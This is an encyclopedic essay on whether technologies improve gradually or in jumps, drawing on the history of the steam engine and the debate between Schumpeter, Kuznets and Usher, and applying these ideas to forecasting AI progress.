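# Gradual and discontinuous technological progress: Schumpeter, Rosenberg and AI forecasting

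## What gradual and discontinuous progress mean

Historians and economists have disagreed for more than a century about how important technologies arrive. Some give most of the credit to breakthroughs, such as a new engine or drug, that depart from everything before them. Others point to the many smaller problems solved in the decades before and after a breakthrough, mostly by people who are now forgotten. Since about 2008, researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the same question, because it bears on how fast the abilities of AI systems could change and how much warning people would get.

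Part of the disagreement is about what "sudden" means. The word may describe changes in what a technology can do, how many people use it, or how it affects the economy, and these changes can happen at very different speeds.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists divide the life of a technology into *invention*, the first working version; *innovation*, the first commercial use; and *diffusion*, the spread among users. The American engineer Percy Spencer developed the microwave oven at the end of the Second World War from radar equipment, whose magnetron tubes produce short radio waves that heat the water in food. The first commercial model went on sale in 1947. A home version followed in 1955, but it was too large and expensive for most households. A countertop model came out in 1967, and households began buying in large numbers only in the late 1970s, when the price had come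 down. The arrival of the microwave oven can therefore be dated to the 1940s or some thirty years later, depending on which stage is used.

Gaps of this length are common. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, a survey of the research, dates invention from the first occurrence of the idea, a little earlier than the definition above does. He reports that several decades often pass before anyone sells the result. Besides a working device, a firm needs production skills, knowledge of the market, a way to distribute the product, and money. Sometimes a vital component does not yet exist.

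The product also changes in the meantime. The first versions of almost all significant innovations were crude and unreliable, and Fagerberg quotes a 1986 paper by Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who argued that later improvements may be "vastly more important, economically, than the initial availability of the invention". If they are right, no single date marks an innovation's entry into the economy. The restaurant microwave oven of 1947 and the countertop model of 1967 work on the same principle, but only the later one was worth having at home.

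Economists usually credit the three-part scheme to Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), whose theory of discontinuous economic development is the classic argument that change comes suddenly. That may give him too much credit, because Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces the sequence of invention followed by diffusion to anthropologists, who devised it to settle a dispute about how cultures change.

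### Three shapes of progress

Suppose a measure of performance stands at 100 and doubles every ten years. The invented figures below compare that trend with three other patterns of progress that people often call "sudden" or "explosive" without distinguishing them.

| Year | Old trend | Jump in level | Change in growth rate | Fast but smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
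| 20 | 400 | 3,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 800 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 12,800 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 102,400 |

In the jump column, a single advance just before the reading for year 20 multiplies performance by eight. At the old pace of doubling every ten years, that gain would have taken thirty years, so forecasters would call this a *discontinuity* of thirty years. Afterwards performance returns to the old pace and stays thirty years ahead of the old trend.

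The next column has no such moment. The reading in year 20 is exactly what everyone expected, but the measure doubles every five years from then on. Its lead over the old trend is ten years by year 30, twenty by year 40 and thirty by year 50. It matches the jump column in year 50 and exceeds it after that.

The last column reaches the highest figures but has no break. Its doubling time is five years throughout, so anyone could have calculated the sixth reading from the first two.

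*Jolting Technologies* (2025), a preprint on acceleration in AI, writes *C*(*t*) for a technology's capability at time *t*, *C*′(*t*) for its rate of improvement and *C*″(*t*) for the acceleration of that improvement. Every exponential curve accelerates in this sense. Even the old trend gains 100 points in its first decade and 1,600 in its fifth, so acceleration alone cannot distinguish the three shapes. The proportional growth rate, *g* = *C*′/*C*, can distinguish them. It is constant at about 7 per cent a year on the old trend and about 14 in the last column. A change in growth rate moves *g* from 7 to 14, where it stays. A jump sends *g* very high for a moment before it falls back to 7. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the jump is a step, the change in growth rate is a bend, and fast but smooth growth is a steep straight line.

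History has examples of both gradual and discontinuous progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected data on 38 technological trends for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump, releasing as much energy per unit of weight as explosives would have reached about seven thousand years later on the earlier trend. Book production in Western Europe began to grow faster shortly after the printing press arrived, doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. Telecommunications grew fast and smoothly. The group multiplied the amount of information a link carries by the distance it carries it, and found no departure from trend of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

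A sudden jump can also coincide with a change in the rate of progress. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and researchers track the highest temperature at which any of them does so. In 1987 a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen pushed that record 140 years ahead of its trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but around the time of this discovery the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year.

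Distinguishing a jump from a change in growth rate requires frequent readings, which old data seldom provide. The book series has only one figure for every fifty or hundred years. For the invented measure, the jump column and the growth-rate column both have values of 100, 200 and 25,600 in years 0, 10 and 50, so someone with readings for only those years could not tell which history had taken place.

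### The choice of measure

Whether progress looks gradual or discontinuous also depends on which measure is plotted. The figure of seven thousand years for nuclear weapons in 1945 refers to energy per unit of weight, which matters a great deal if an aircraft has to carry the bomb. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of destruction, though it considers the evidence weak.

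Four measures recur in this debate: the best performance achieved, the cost, the number of users, and national productivity, or output per hour of work. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, compared how the American economy took up electricity, in an era they date from 1894 to 1930, and information technology, from 1971 onwards. The price of information technology fell much faster, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than at other times, and it slowed at the start of each. Information technology therefore looks more abrupt when measured by price, and electricity when measured by adoption, while the early productivity figures might suggest that neither had much effect.

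Performance can be expected to change somewhat more abruptly than diffusion or productivity. A single machine can set a performance record, while diffusion depends on the decisions of millions of buyers. Productivity is averaged over everything a country produces, including things the new technology has not affected.

Electricity and information technology are also *general purpose technologies*, whose economic effects depend heavily on other people's inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, defined such a technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes research in those industries more productive. The semiconductor is an example, since makers of computers, cars and telephones all built new products around it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system among its historical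 cases, so the term can cover ways of organising work as well as machines.

A *threshold effect* is a jump in one measure of a technology that appears when smooth progress on another measure passes some minimum. For example, the playing strength of chess computers rose steadily for decades, but the answer to "can a machine beat the world champion in a match?" changed from no to yes in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump that reaches ten years ahead of trend. The largest, in 2008, was four years, and new hardware explains part of it. The list is incomplete evidence about 1997, because it ranks programs on standard hardware and the machine that won, IBM's Deep Blue, was purpose-built. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess computers took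 about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to a superhuman one.

Any technology will show a jump on a sufficiently narrow measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of one brand of scooter, whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Measured in years of earlier progress, that is an infinite discontinuity, but an uninteresting one. AI Impacts treats such first steps separately, and argues that if a new technology matters, some broader and older measure should also move. That seems a reasonable test, although it assumes that someone has been tracking the broader measure.

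### Why the shape matters to a forecaster

In the invented figures, a forecaster in year 10 who assumes that the latest reading will double every ten years predicts 1,600 for year 40. That prediction is too low by a factor of eight if a jump intervenes, and by a factor of four if the growth rate changes. In the fast but smooth case, extrapolating from that column's own past growth gives exactly the right answer, so the errors in the other two cases come from the break in the trend rather than from the speed of progress.

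How much warning governments get is separate from how much time they have to respond. Suppose that performance of 3,200 would be dangerous and that governments start to prepare when the measure reaches 400. On the old trend they have thirty years. If growth speeds up in year 20, they have fifteen, but they will believe they have thirty until enough new readings come in. In the fast but smooth column they also have fifteen, but they could have known that from the beginning. The jump leaves them no time because it carries the measure past 400 and 3,200 at once.

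Progress without a jump can therefore still leave little time to respond. If the doubling time were a few months instead of five years, the smooth rise from 400 to 3,200 would finish before most legislatures could pass a bill. Conversely, a jump in one measure may be predictable from another. People who followed chess ratings, for example, had grounds to expect a machine champion well before there was one.

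In AI, the worry is usually about progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. AI Impacts thinks a large discontinuity in that progress would make it more likely that one company or state gains a decisive advantage over all others, or that a great deal depends on a single deployment. Under gradual progress, rivals would probably have systems nearly as good, and people could learn from earlier, weaker systems.

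Writers who expect sudden change think a few radical advances account for most of the progress that matters. In their view, AGI may require another such advance, or may improve itself rapidly once it can do AI research. Past trends would then be a poor guide to the decisive years, and people would need to take precautions before any clear sign of the change appeared.

Writers who expect gradual change hold that technologies start out crude and become powerful through a long series of improvements, with each version only slightly better than the one it replaces. If they are right, past trends in capability remain useful for forecasting, and even a celebrated breakthrough will usually fall close to the earlier trend.

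The two camps sometimes have different curves of progress in mind. A feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research is a standard reason to expect sudden change, but AI Impacts points out that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. Instead, the growth rate would keep rising. If it rose quickly enough, the distinction might not matter to the people living through it.

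Schumpeter fits less neatly into this dispute than his reputation suggests, because his discontinuities were in the economy. The historian of economics Ballandonne summarises him as arguing that only innovations, not inventions by themselves, matter economically, and that innovations are a prime cause of business cycles. The Open University's *What is innovation?* lists the five things he meant by innovation: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials and a new form of organisation. At least the last three can happen without any device performing better than before. AI forecasters mostly ask about capability, meaning what the best system can do, whether or not anyone has found a way to sell it. Capability could jump without disturbing the economy for years, while steady progress could overturn an industry in the year the systems became cheap enough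 to use.

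## 1698–1880s: Steam power

The capability of steam engines jumped about eighty years before steam had its largest effect on the economy. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and within a decade his engines did about twice as much work per bushel of coal as the best earlier engines. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830 and added the most between 1850 and 1870. In the meantime, engineers had to work through a series of problems that Watt's idea had created or left unsolved.

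### Savery, Newcomen and Watt

Flooding limited how deep seventeenth-century British miners could dig. In 1690 the French scientist Denis Papin described a device that could lift a weight using steam. He heated a little water in a cylinder, and the steam pushed up a piston. When the cylinder cooled, the steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston back down. The device could not repeat its stroke unaided, and a single vessel served as boiler, cylinder and condenser. *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, a history of the engine's design, describes later progress as gradually moving these three jobs to separate parts.

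In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump that could repeat its cycle. The operator let steam from a boiler into an iron vessel full of water, and the steam forced the water up a pipe. He then shut off the steam and poured cold water over the vessel. The steam inside condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed more water up from the mine to fill the vacuum. Suction could raise water only 20 to 30 feet, and steam pressure could raise it about as far again. Higher lifts needed steam pressures that the boilers of the time could not safely hold.

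Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, removed both limits in 1712 by using a piston and steam at atmospheric pressure. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rod from the other. The weight of the rod pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down and lifted the rod. Miners could reach deeper water by lengthening the rod, without raising the steam pressure.

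The historian Donald Cardwell called this engine "the greatest single step forward in the whole history of mechanical power". Its ability to drain deep mines was less new. By 1600, water-powered machines of a type first built in Saxony and Slovakia were draining mines 700 or 800 feet deep, but the British had failed to adopt them.

Newcomen's engine burned a great deal of coal because every stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder. This hardly mattered at coal mines, but it did in Cornwall, where the copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea. Watt added a *separate condenser*, a second vessel that stayed cold. Steam from the cylinder flowed into it and condensed there, so the cylinder could stay hot.

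### From idea to saleable engine

Watt's design needed a much better cylinder. Newcomen's workmen could not bore one accurately either, but they sealed the gap around the piston with a leather disc and a layer of water. In Watt's engine, the water would have cooled the cylinder. Rosenberg (1969) writes in *The Direction of Technological Change* that Watt's first engine had a tin cylinder, hammered to shape against a block of hardwood, and that Watt stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags instead.

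After a long search, Watt found a sufficiently accurate boring mill, a machine for cutting round holes in metal, which belonged to the ironmaster John Wilkinson. According to Rosenberg, the engine became commercially practical with the use of this mill. This is an early case of what he called a technical imbalance, in which improving one part exposes the limits of another. Watt also replaced water with oil or grease as the seal, one of several changes that the engineer William Pole listed in *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844).

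Newcomen's engine could work a pump, which needs only an intermittent pull, but it moved too unevenly to give mills the steady rotation they needed. Some factory owners used an engine to pump water over a waterwheel, which then drove the machines. Watt's *double-acting* engine pushed the piston in both directions by letting steam in at each end of the cylinder in turn. The chain that joined the piston to the beam could pull but not push, so he replaced it, first with a toothed rack and then with the *parallel motion*, a linkage of rods that could do both.

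### The duty of steam engines, 1712–1844

Coal was the largest running cost of a pumping engine, so Watt compared engines by their *duty*, the pounds of water an engine could lift one foot per bushel of coal. The table gives the duty of the best engines and the yearly growth calculated from it.

| Period | Best duty, in millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1712–1772 | 3.2 (assumed) to 9.45 | 1.8% |
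| 1772–1777 | 9.45 to 18 | 14% |
| 1777–1798 | 18 to 27 | 1.9% |
| 1798–1813 | 27 to 26.4 | −0.1% |
| 1813–1835 | 26.4 to 91.7 | 5.8% |
| 1835–1844 | 91.7 to about 100 | 1.0% |

The earliest part of the table is the least certain. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton surveyed fifteen Newcomen engines at Newcastle. According to Pole's treatise, their duty averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 to 7.44 million. The table assumes that the engine of 1712 had the same duty as the worst of these. Smeaton then varied the parts of a model engine one at a time to find the best proportions, and in 1772 he built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million. The figure of 18 million is for Watt's first pumping engines, which reached Cornwall in 1777. Writers also differed on the weight of a bushel of coal, which some took as 84 pounds and Pole as about 94, but an error of that size would not change the pattern.

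On these figures, Watt's engines achieved in five years what would have taken 36 at the earlier rate, a discontinuity of about thirty years. If the engine of 1712 was better than assumed, earlier progress was slower and the jump is larger. A forecaster who looked only at Smeaton's improvements between 1769 and 1772, when duty was rising by 8 per cent a year, would put Watt about three years ahead of the trend.

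Watt had a financial interest in how people measured his engine's improvement over earlier ones. He and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the money they saved on coal, and the agreed baseline for the savings was a pair of old engines with a duty of 7.04 million. Pole notes in his treatise that this baseline left out Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50 per cent. Watt admitted this in a letter to Smeaton: "our own interest makes us except your improved engines". Watt's first engines were 2.6 times as good as the old pair and 1.9 times as good as Smeaton's best. Smeaton himself concluded that they did double the duty of his own.

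Ordinary engines performed well below the best. A 1798 survey of Watt engines in Cornwall, which Pole reproduces, gives an average duty of only 15.8 million, while the best reliable engine achieved 27 million. Watt reportedly inspected that engine and pronounced it perfect. Forty years later, the best engine in Cornwall had three times its duty.

### High pressure and shared results in Cornwall

Much of the later gain came from using steam at high pressure and letting it expand. The engine took in steam for only the first part of the stroke, then a valve closed and the trapped steam expanded to finish the stroke. Watt knew the principle, but his low-pressure steam had little force left once the valve closed.

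Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, was broad enough to keep other engineers from developing improvements. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that it slowed innovation considerably. The end of the patent did not restart progress by itself. Mine owners were content to stop paying royalties and neglected their engines, and the best duty in 1813 was slightly lower than in 1798.

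In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing a monthly report on their engines. Its first editor, Joel Lean, listed each engine's duty, technical details and working methods, so everyone could see which designs did best. The following year Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine that combined expansion with Watt's condenser. He did not patent it, and other engineers copied the layout.

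Over the next thirty years engineers raised the pressure, closed the valve earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, found these changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made each one, or when. Some of the gain came from improving existing engines. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine had a duty of 16 million when Lean first reported on it in 1811. By 1814 its duty had doubled to 32 million, an improvement as large as Watt's original one.

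Progress in Cornwall was also somewhat uneven. Between 1826 and 1828 the best duty in Lean's reports rose from 45.2 to 76.8 million, around the time the engineer Samuel Grose introduced insulation against heat loss. Such a gain would have taken thirteen years at the average pace since 1813, and nearly sixty at the pace since 1817. Average duty rose more steadily, from 19.3 million in 1812 to 48.7 million in 1838, or 3.6 per cent a year.

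The economist Robert Allen calls this kind of sharing among rivals *collective invention*. It suited Cornish mining, where investors often held shares in several mines and so gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked from one commission to the next, and a good published result helped them find more work. Resentment of Watt's royalties had also made patents unpopular. Nuvolari calculates in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852, although its pumping engines were then the most efficient in the country.

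Nuvolari credits the reports with the faster progress. The timing fits, but Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of the first report, and the growth of copper mining gave engineers many new engines to experiment on. The evidence does not show how much each of these contributed. Lancashire had no equivalent reports, and its mill owners kept low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s, but they also had less to gain from saving fuel because their coal was cheap.

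Many engineers elsewhere did not believe the Cornish results. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Lean's figure for the best engine that year was 84.2 million. The theory was wrong, and Cornish engineers had made their gains without a better one, by comparing results and trying small changes. Their rapid progress lasted until about 1846, after which improvements became harder to find.

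### From mine pump to power station

For a long time people thought of the steam engine only as a pump. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg uses its later applications as an example of how hard it is to foresee how an invention will be used. Textile mills and ironworks adopted the engine once it could produce rotary motion, but water remained a cheap source of power for many factories. However, water power tied manufacturers to places with suitable terrain and climate, as Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*.

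High-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830. It fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture used hardly any.

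Steam transport grew much faster. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 per cent of a year's national output. Schumpeter later used railways as a leading example of discontinuous change.

Steam faced stronger competition from the older technology at sea. Rosenberg notes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared. New machinery cut the crew a sailing ship needed by two-thirds. Steamships had nevertheless displaced sail by the beginning of the twentieth century. One steamship, the enormous *Great Eastern*, later became an example in the debate about AI.

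Late in the nineteenth century, steam engines began to drive electric generators. This gave steam power a much wider reach, since electricity could travel long distances and run small machines. Electricity generation also helped make the piston engine obsolete. Steam turbines, in which steam spins a set of blades, replaced piston engines in power stations, and factories could run on electricity instead of keeping their own engines.

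### The delayed effect on productivity

Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker. For each period, he took the growth of steam capital per worker, weighted by its share of national income, and added the resources saved as steam power and rail transport became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.9 in constant prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, this saved the equivalent of 1.84 per cent of national output, or about 0.05 per cent for each of the forty years.

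| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about eighty years, and in the 2004 version of the paper he places the peak about a hundred years after it. Both figures fit the period from 1850 to 1870, which began 81 years after the patent and ended 101 years after it. Most of steam's contribution in that period came from railways, a use that hardly existed in Watt's lifetime. Even then, steam contributed less than the 0.68 points a year that Crafts gives for information technology in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

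The estimates leave out *spillovers*, the gains that steam made possible in other activities but that earned its suppliers nothing. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They were probably larger afterwards, when better engines and cheaper transport helped industry to concentrate in cities. Including them would therefore raise the estimated effect of steam after 1850 but barely change it before then. The method behind these estimates cannot show how fast the economy would have grown if nobody had invented the steam engine.

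### Which measures jumped

The fuel efficiency of steam engines jumped in the 1770s, but faster growth after 1811 raised it more. Watt's first engines nearly doubled the best efficiency, and Cornish engineers multiplied it by 3.5 between 1813 and 1835. On a logarithmic scale, Watt's initial improvement accounts for about a quarter of the rise in efficiency from the best engine of 1769 to the best of 1844.

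Productivity grew slowly until 1830 and then faster as the railways spread, but the growth of steam power in use had no comparable break. Crafts, using figures from an earlier study, puts Britain's steam power at 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, 2.06 million in 1870 and 9.66 million in 1907. Growth averaged between 4 and 7 per cent a year in every interval, although figures so far apart could hide shorter bursts. Steam did not match water power until 1830 because it grew steadily from a very small base.

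A forecaster in 1800 who knew only the first two of those figures and assumed a constant growth rate would have predicted about 6.4 million horsepower for 1907. That is two-thirds of the true number, even though the engine's design, fuel consumption and main uses had all changed by then. In 1813, the best duty had not risen for fifteen years, so the same method would have predicted none of the Cornish improvement.

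## 1911–1955: Schumpeter's case for discontinuity and Usher's reply

Joseph Schumpeter and the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher were colleagues at Harvard, and both used the history of steam and railways. Schumpeter concluded that economic development happens in jumps, and Usher that technical change consists of a very large number of small steps. They disagreed less than this suggests, because Schumpeter was mainly describing markets, firms and methods of production, while Usher was describing how people come to invent things.

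### The circular flow and the railway

*The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter, 1934), the English version of a book Schumpeter published in German in 1911, begins with an economy in which nothing new happens. A farmer grows about as much grain as last year because experience has taught him how much he can sell. The butcher's sales depend on what the tailor earns, the tailor's on what the shoemaker earns, and so on back to the butcher. Schumpeter calls this the *circular flow*. People in it act sensibly but follow habit, and competition leaves firms with just enough revenue to cover their costs.

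Such an economy can still change a great deal as populations grow, harvests fail, tastes shift and businesses adapt. A small shop may become a great department store through many small steps, but Schumpeter did not count this as development, because ordinary economic theory could already explain it. He reserved the word for changes that come from within the economy and that no series of small adjustments could produce. In a footnote he added after the first edition, he wrote that you could add "as many mail coaches as you please" and "you will never get a railway thereby".

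This definition classifies a change by its path and sets no minimum speed. A railway that took thirty years to build would count as discontinuous, while a shop that grew into a department store in five years would not. Schumpeter believed that economies had changed discontinuously, but he concentrated on such changes mainly because he thought they could explain profit, interest and business cycles, which the circular flow could not.

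### Entrepreneurs, credit and clusters

Schumpeter called the jump a *new combination*, in which someone takes labour, land and materials out of their existing uses and employs them differently. His five kinds of innovation are all new combinations, and none requires a scientific discovery.

For Schumpeter, a person is an *entrepreneur* only while carrying out a new combination, and becomes an ordinary manager after settling down to run the resulting business. He gave three reasons why few people can play this role. Entrepreneurs have to act without the information that routine provides, overcome their own habits of thought, and face resistance from threatened businesses, potential partners and customers. He compared the ability to singing, which almost everyone can do a little but few can do as well as Caruso.

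Schumpeter did not think entrepreneurs had to be inventors. In his theory, new possibilities are always available, "abundantly accumulated by all sorts of people", but the ability to act on them is scarce.

Entrepreneurs also need money, and the circular flow has no large pool of idle savings for them to borrow. Banks supply the money by creating new deposits when they make loans. Entrepreneurs spend it on labour and materials, outbidding the firms that already use them, so established firms face higher costs before any new product appears. New firms usually carry out the new combinations, and Schumpeter gave the example that stagecoach owners do not in general build railways.

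The last step in the argument explains booms and depressions. The first entrepreneur in a field faces the most resistance. Success makes it easier for others to follow, and since moderate ability is more common than great ability, the followers come in growing numbers. They also spread to other industries, where they can copy methods or use the new products. Their spending causes a boom, which ends for three reasons:

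- The competition for labour and materials has raised the costs of the older firms.
- After a few years the new products reach the market at about the same time, and prices fall.
- The entrepreneurs repay their loans, which removes the extra money just as the extra goods arrive.

The depression that follows is the period when the rest of the economy adapts. Schumpeter recognised that his explanation depends on new enterprises appearing in clusters. If they appeared independently of one another, he wrote, each disturbance would be small and local, and the economy would absorb it without a boom or a depression. He expected cycles to become milder as innovation became more familiar and large companies took over more of it.

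### Long waves and creative destruction

In *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter applied this theory to Britain, the United States and Germany from the 1780s onwards. He distinguished three kinds of cycle, lasting about fifty years, eight or nine years, and forty months, and named each after an economist who had described it. He attributed the fifty-year waves, or *Kondratieffs*, to the largest innovations. The two volumes contain no single table of dates, so the economist Simon Kuznets compiled one for his review, *Schumpeter's Business Cycles* (1940), and Schumpeter checked it.

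| Leading innovations | Prosperity | Recession | Depression | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles, iron, steam power | 1787–1800 | 1801–1813 | 1814–1827 | 1828–1842 |
| Railways | 1843–1857 | 1858–1869 | 1870–1885 | 1886–1897 |
| Electricity, cars | 1898–1911 | 1912–1925 | 1926–1939 | – |

These dates are supposed to show when an innovation was transforming the economy, which could be long after it first worked. Railways were running well before 1843, and electricity was familiar before 1898. The railway wave agrees fairly well with Crafts's estimates, in which railways added most to British productivity between 1850 and 1870. Steam engines fit the first wave less well, since Crafts found that they added almost nothing before 1830, so cotton and iron would have to account for most of that wave.

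In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter named the process "creative destruction". He described it as a process that "incessantly revolutionizes" the economy from within, destroying the old structure as it creates a new one. His examples include the change from the water wheel to the modern power plant and from the mail coach to the aeroplane. He thought economists paid too much attention to price competition. Competition from new products, technologies, sources of supply and types of organisation mattered more to him, because it strikes at firms' "foundations and their very lives". He argued that people should judge the process over decades or centuries, since its effects take so long to appear.

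Schumpeter claimed that new firms displace old ones, that new methods replace old ones instead of growing out of them, and that these changes come in bursts. None of these claims requires a sudden improvement in what machines can do. He did not claim that the first railway was far better than the best mail coach, or that inventions arrive without a long history. *The Theory of Economic Development* says that every phase of development rests on earlier ones.

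Schumpeter was pessimistic about forecasting. In a later essay, he distinguished an *adaptive response*, in which firms do more of what they already do, from a *creative response*, in which they do something outside existing practice. He wrote that an observer with all the facts can always explain a creative response afterwards but can "practically never" understand it beforehand. If he was right, a forecaster might correctly predict how fast locomotives would run and still fail to predict how businesses would use them.

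### Kuznets's objections

Kuznets accepted that economies develop unevenly and that entrepreneurs matter, but he did not think Schumpeter had explained why innovations cluster. Schumpeter relied on the scarcity of great entrepreneurial ability. But the way ability is distributed among people at one moment does not imply that innovations will be frequent in one decade and rare in the next. Kuznets asked why a brilliant entrepreneur should wait for the imitators to finish before starting something else, if there are always more possibilities to exploit. The result could just as well be a steady stream of innovations, each with its own followers.

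Kuznets considered several ways to defend Schumpeter's argument. Great entrepreneurs might be so scarce that some periods have none, but then their supply would have to rise and fall in cycles, which would need explaining. Or a major innovation could disturb prices so badly that nobody can plan the next one until the economy has settled. Schumpeter did say that a boom makes rational planning difficult. Kuznets replied that if an innovation is defined as something that causes a boom and then a pause, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

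The most promising way to defend Schumpeter's argument was to suppose that inventions themselves come in groups. Kuznets found this plausible for inventions as large as steam power or electricity, but not for the innovations behind the shorter cycles. Even the gap between the largest inventions might result from economic conditions. Electricity may have come late because engineers were still busy with steam.

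Kuznets's second set of objections was statistical. The best evidence for fifty-year waves came from prices and interest rates, and wars had caused the main peaks in prices. Nobody had shown similar waves in production, employment or the volume of trade. Schumpeter mostly judged the cycles by looking at charts, and Kuznets often read the charts differently. Schumpeter saw all three cycles "very well" in the figures for pig iron consumption, while Kuznets could find no trace of the fifty-year wave in those for Britain or Germany.

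The dates were also hard to justify. When a railway boom occurred, defined as the period of fastest growth, depends on how one measures growth. The American network grew fastest in percentage terms before 1842, and added the most miles per year long after 1860. Neither peak falls in the prosperity of 1843–1857. Schumpeter also claimed that every fifty-year wave contained exactly six middle cycles, and each middle cycle exactly three short ones, although a middle cycle of eight or nine years is too short to contain three forty-month cycles, which take ten years.

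These criticisms seriously weaken the case for regular long waves, but they affect the claim that new firms and methods displace old ones much less, because that claim does not depend on timing.

### Usher's cumulative synthesis

Usher (1955), in *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, set out a theory of invention that he had been developing since the 1920s. He distinguished *acts of skill* from *acts of insight*. A trained person can perform an act of skill whenever it is needed, even if the result is partly new. An act of insight arranges existing knowledge in a new way, and nobody can produce one on demand, because it depends on a capable person meeting the right circumstances. Usher took the idea of insight from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people, and in some experiments apes, suddenly see how the parts of a problem fit together.

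He thought a single insight was usually small. An important invention combines many of them, often from people who never met, in a process he called *cumulative synthesis*. It has four steps, which Watt's steam engine can illustrate:

1. **Perception of an unsatisfactory pattern.** Someone notices that existing practice falls short. Watt saw how much steam Newcomen's engine wasted.
2. **Setting of the stage.** Chance or deliberate experiment brings together what a solution needs. Watt was repairing a model of the engine, which let him study the problem closely.
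3. **The primary act of insight.** Someone sees the solution, in this case a separate condenser.
4. **Critical revision and development.** People turn the solution into something that works in practice. Watt needed an accurately bored cylinder, a new seal and several years.

Insight can occur at any step, but the last one relies heavily on skill. This makes it easier to schedule than an insight like Watt's idea for the condenser, for which nobody could have set a deadline. Usher's example was the American engineer Frank Sprague, who contracted to build an electric tramway in Richmond, Virginia, by a fixed date. Sprague missed the deadline because of illness and mechanical trouble, but he did not have to wait for another major invention. For a later contract, for electric trains in Chicago, he held the first test one day late.

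Usher's history of the locomotive is also a good reply to Schumpeter's remark about mail coaches. In 1804 Trevithick adapted a stationary engine to run on a mine's tramway, but it was too heavy for the cast-iron rails. From 1812 a colliery near Leeds used locomotives that pulled full loads at about 2.5 miles per hour, a walking pace but good enough to compete with horses. The Stockton and Darlington Railway later hauled freight by locomotive while contractors ran horse-drawn passenger coaches on the same rails. In 1829 the *Rocket* averaged 15 miles per hour in a competition. Each step needed only to be about as good as the alternative, so mine owners could try it without risking much.

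Schumpeter was right that adding mail coaches would never have produced a railway, but improving colliery tramways did. He could still have answered that the coaching firms did not make those improvements, and that the national railway network put those firms out of business. The change was therefore discontinuous for coach owners, even though engineers had arrived at it gradually.

Usher also thought Schumpeter had the order of events wrong. Schumpeter seemed to assume that an inventor finishes an invention before an entrepreneur introduces it, but firms often begin using a technology while it still has serious faults. Henry Bessemer's converter, which Usher dates to 1854, refined iron in about twenty minutes, while the older process took eight to ten hours for a much smaller quantity. The first firms to license it often got brittle metal because their ores contained phosphorus, so for years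 the process suited only some kinds of iron. Steelmakers could use all the commercially important ores only after other inventors had developed the open-hearth furnace and, in 1878, a furnace lining that removed phosphorus.

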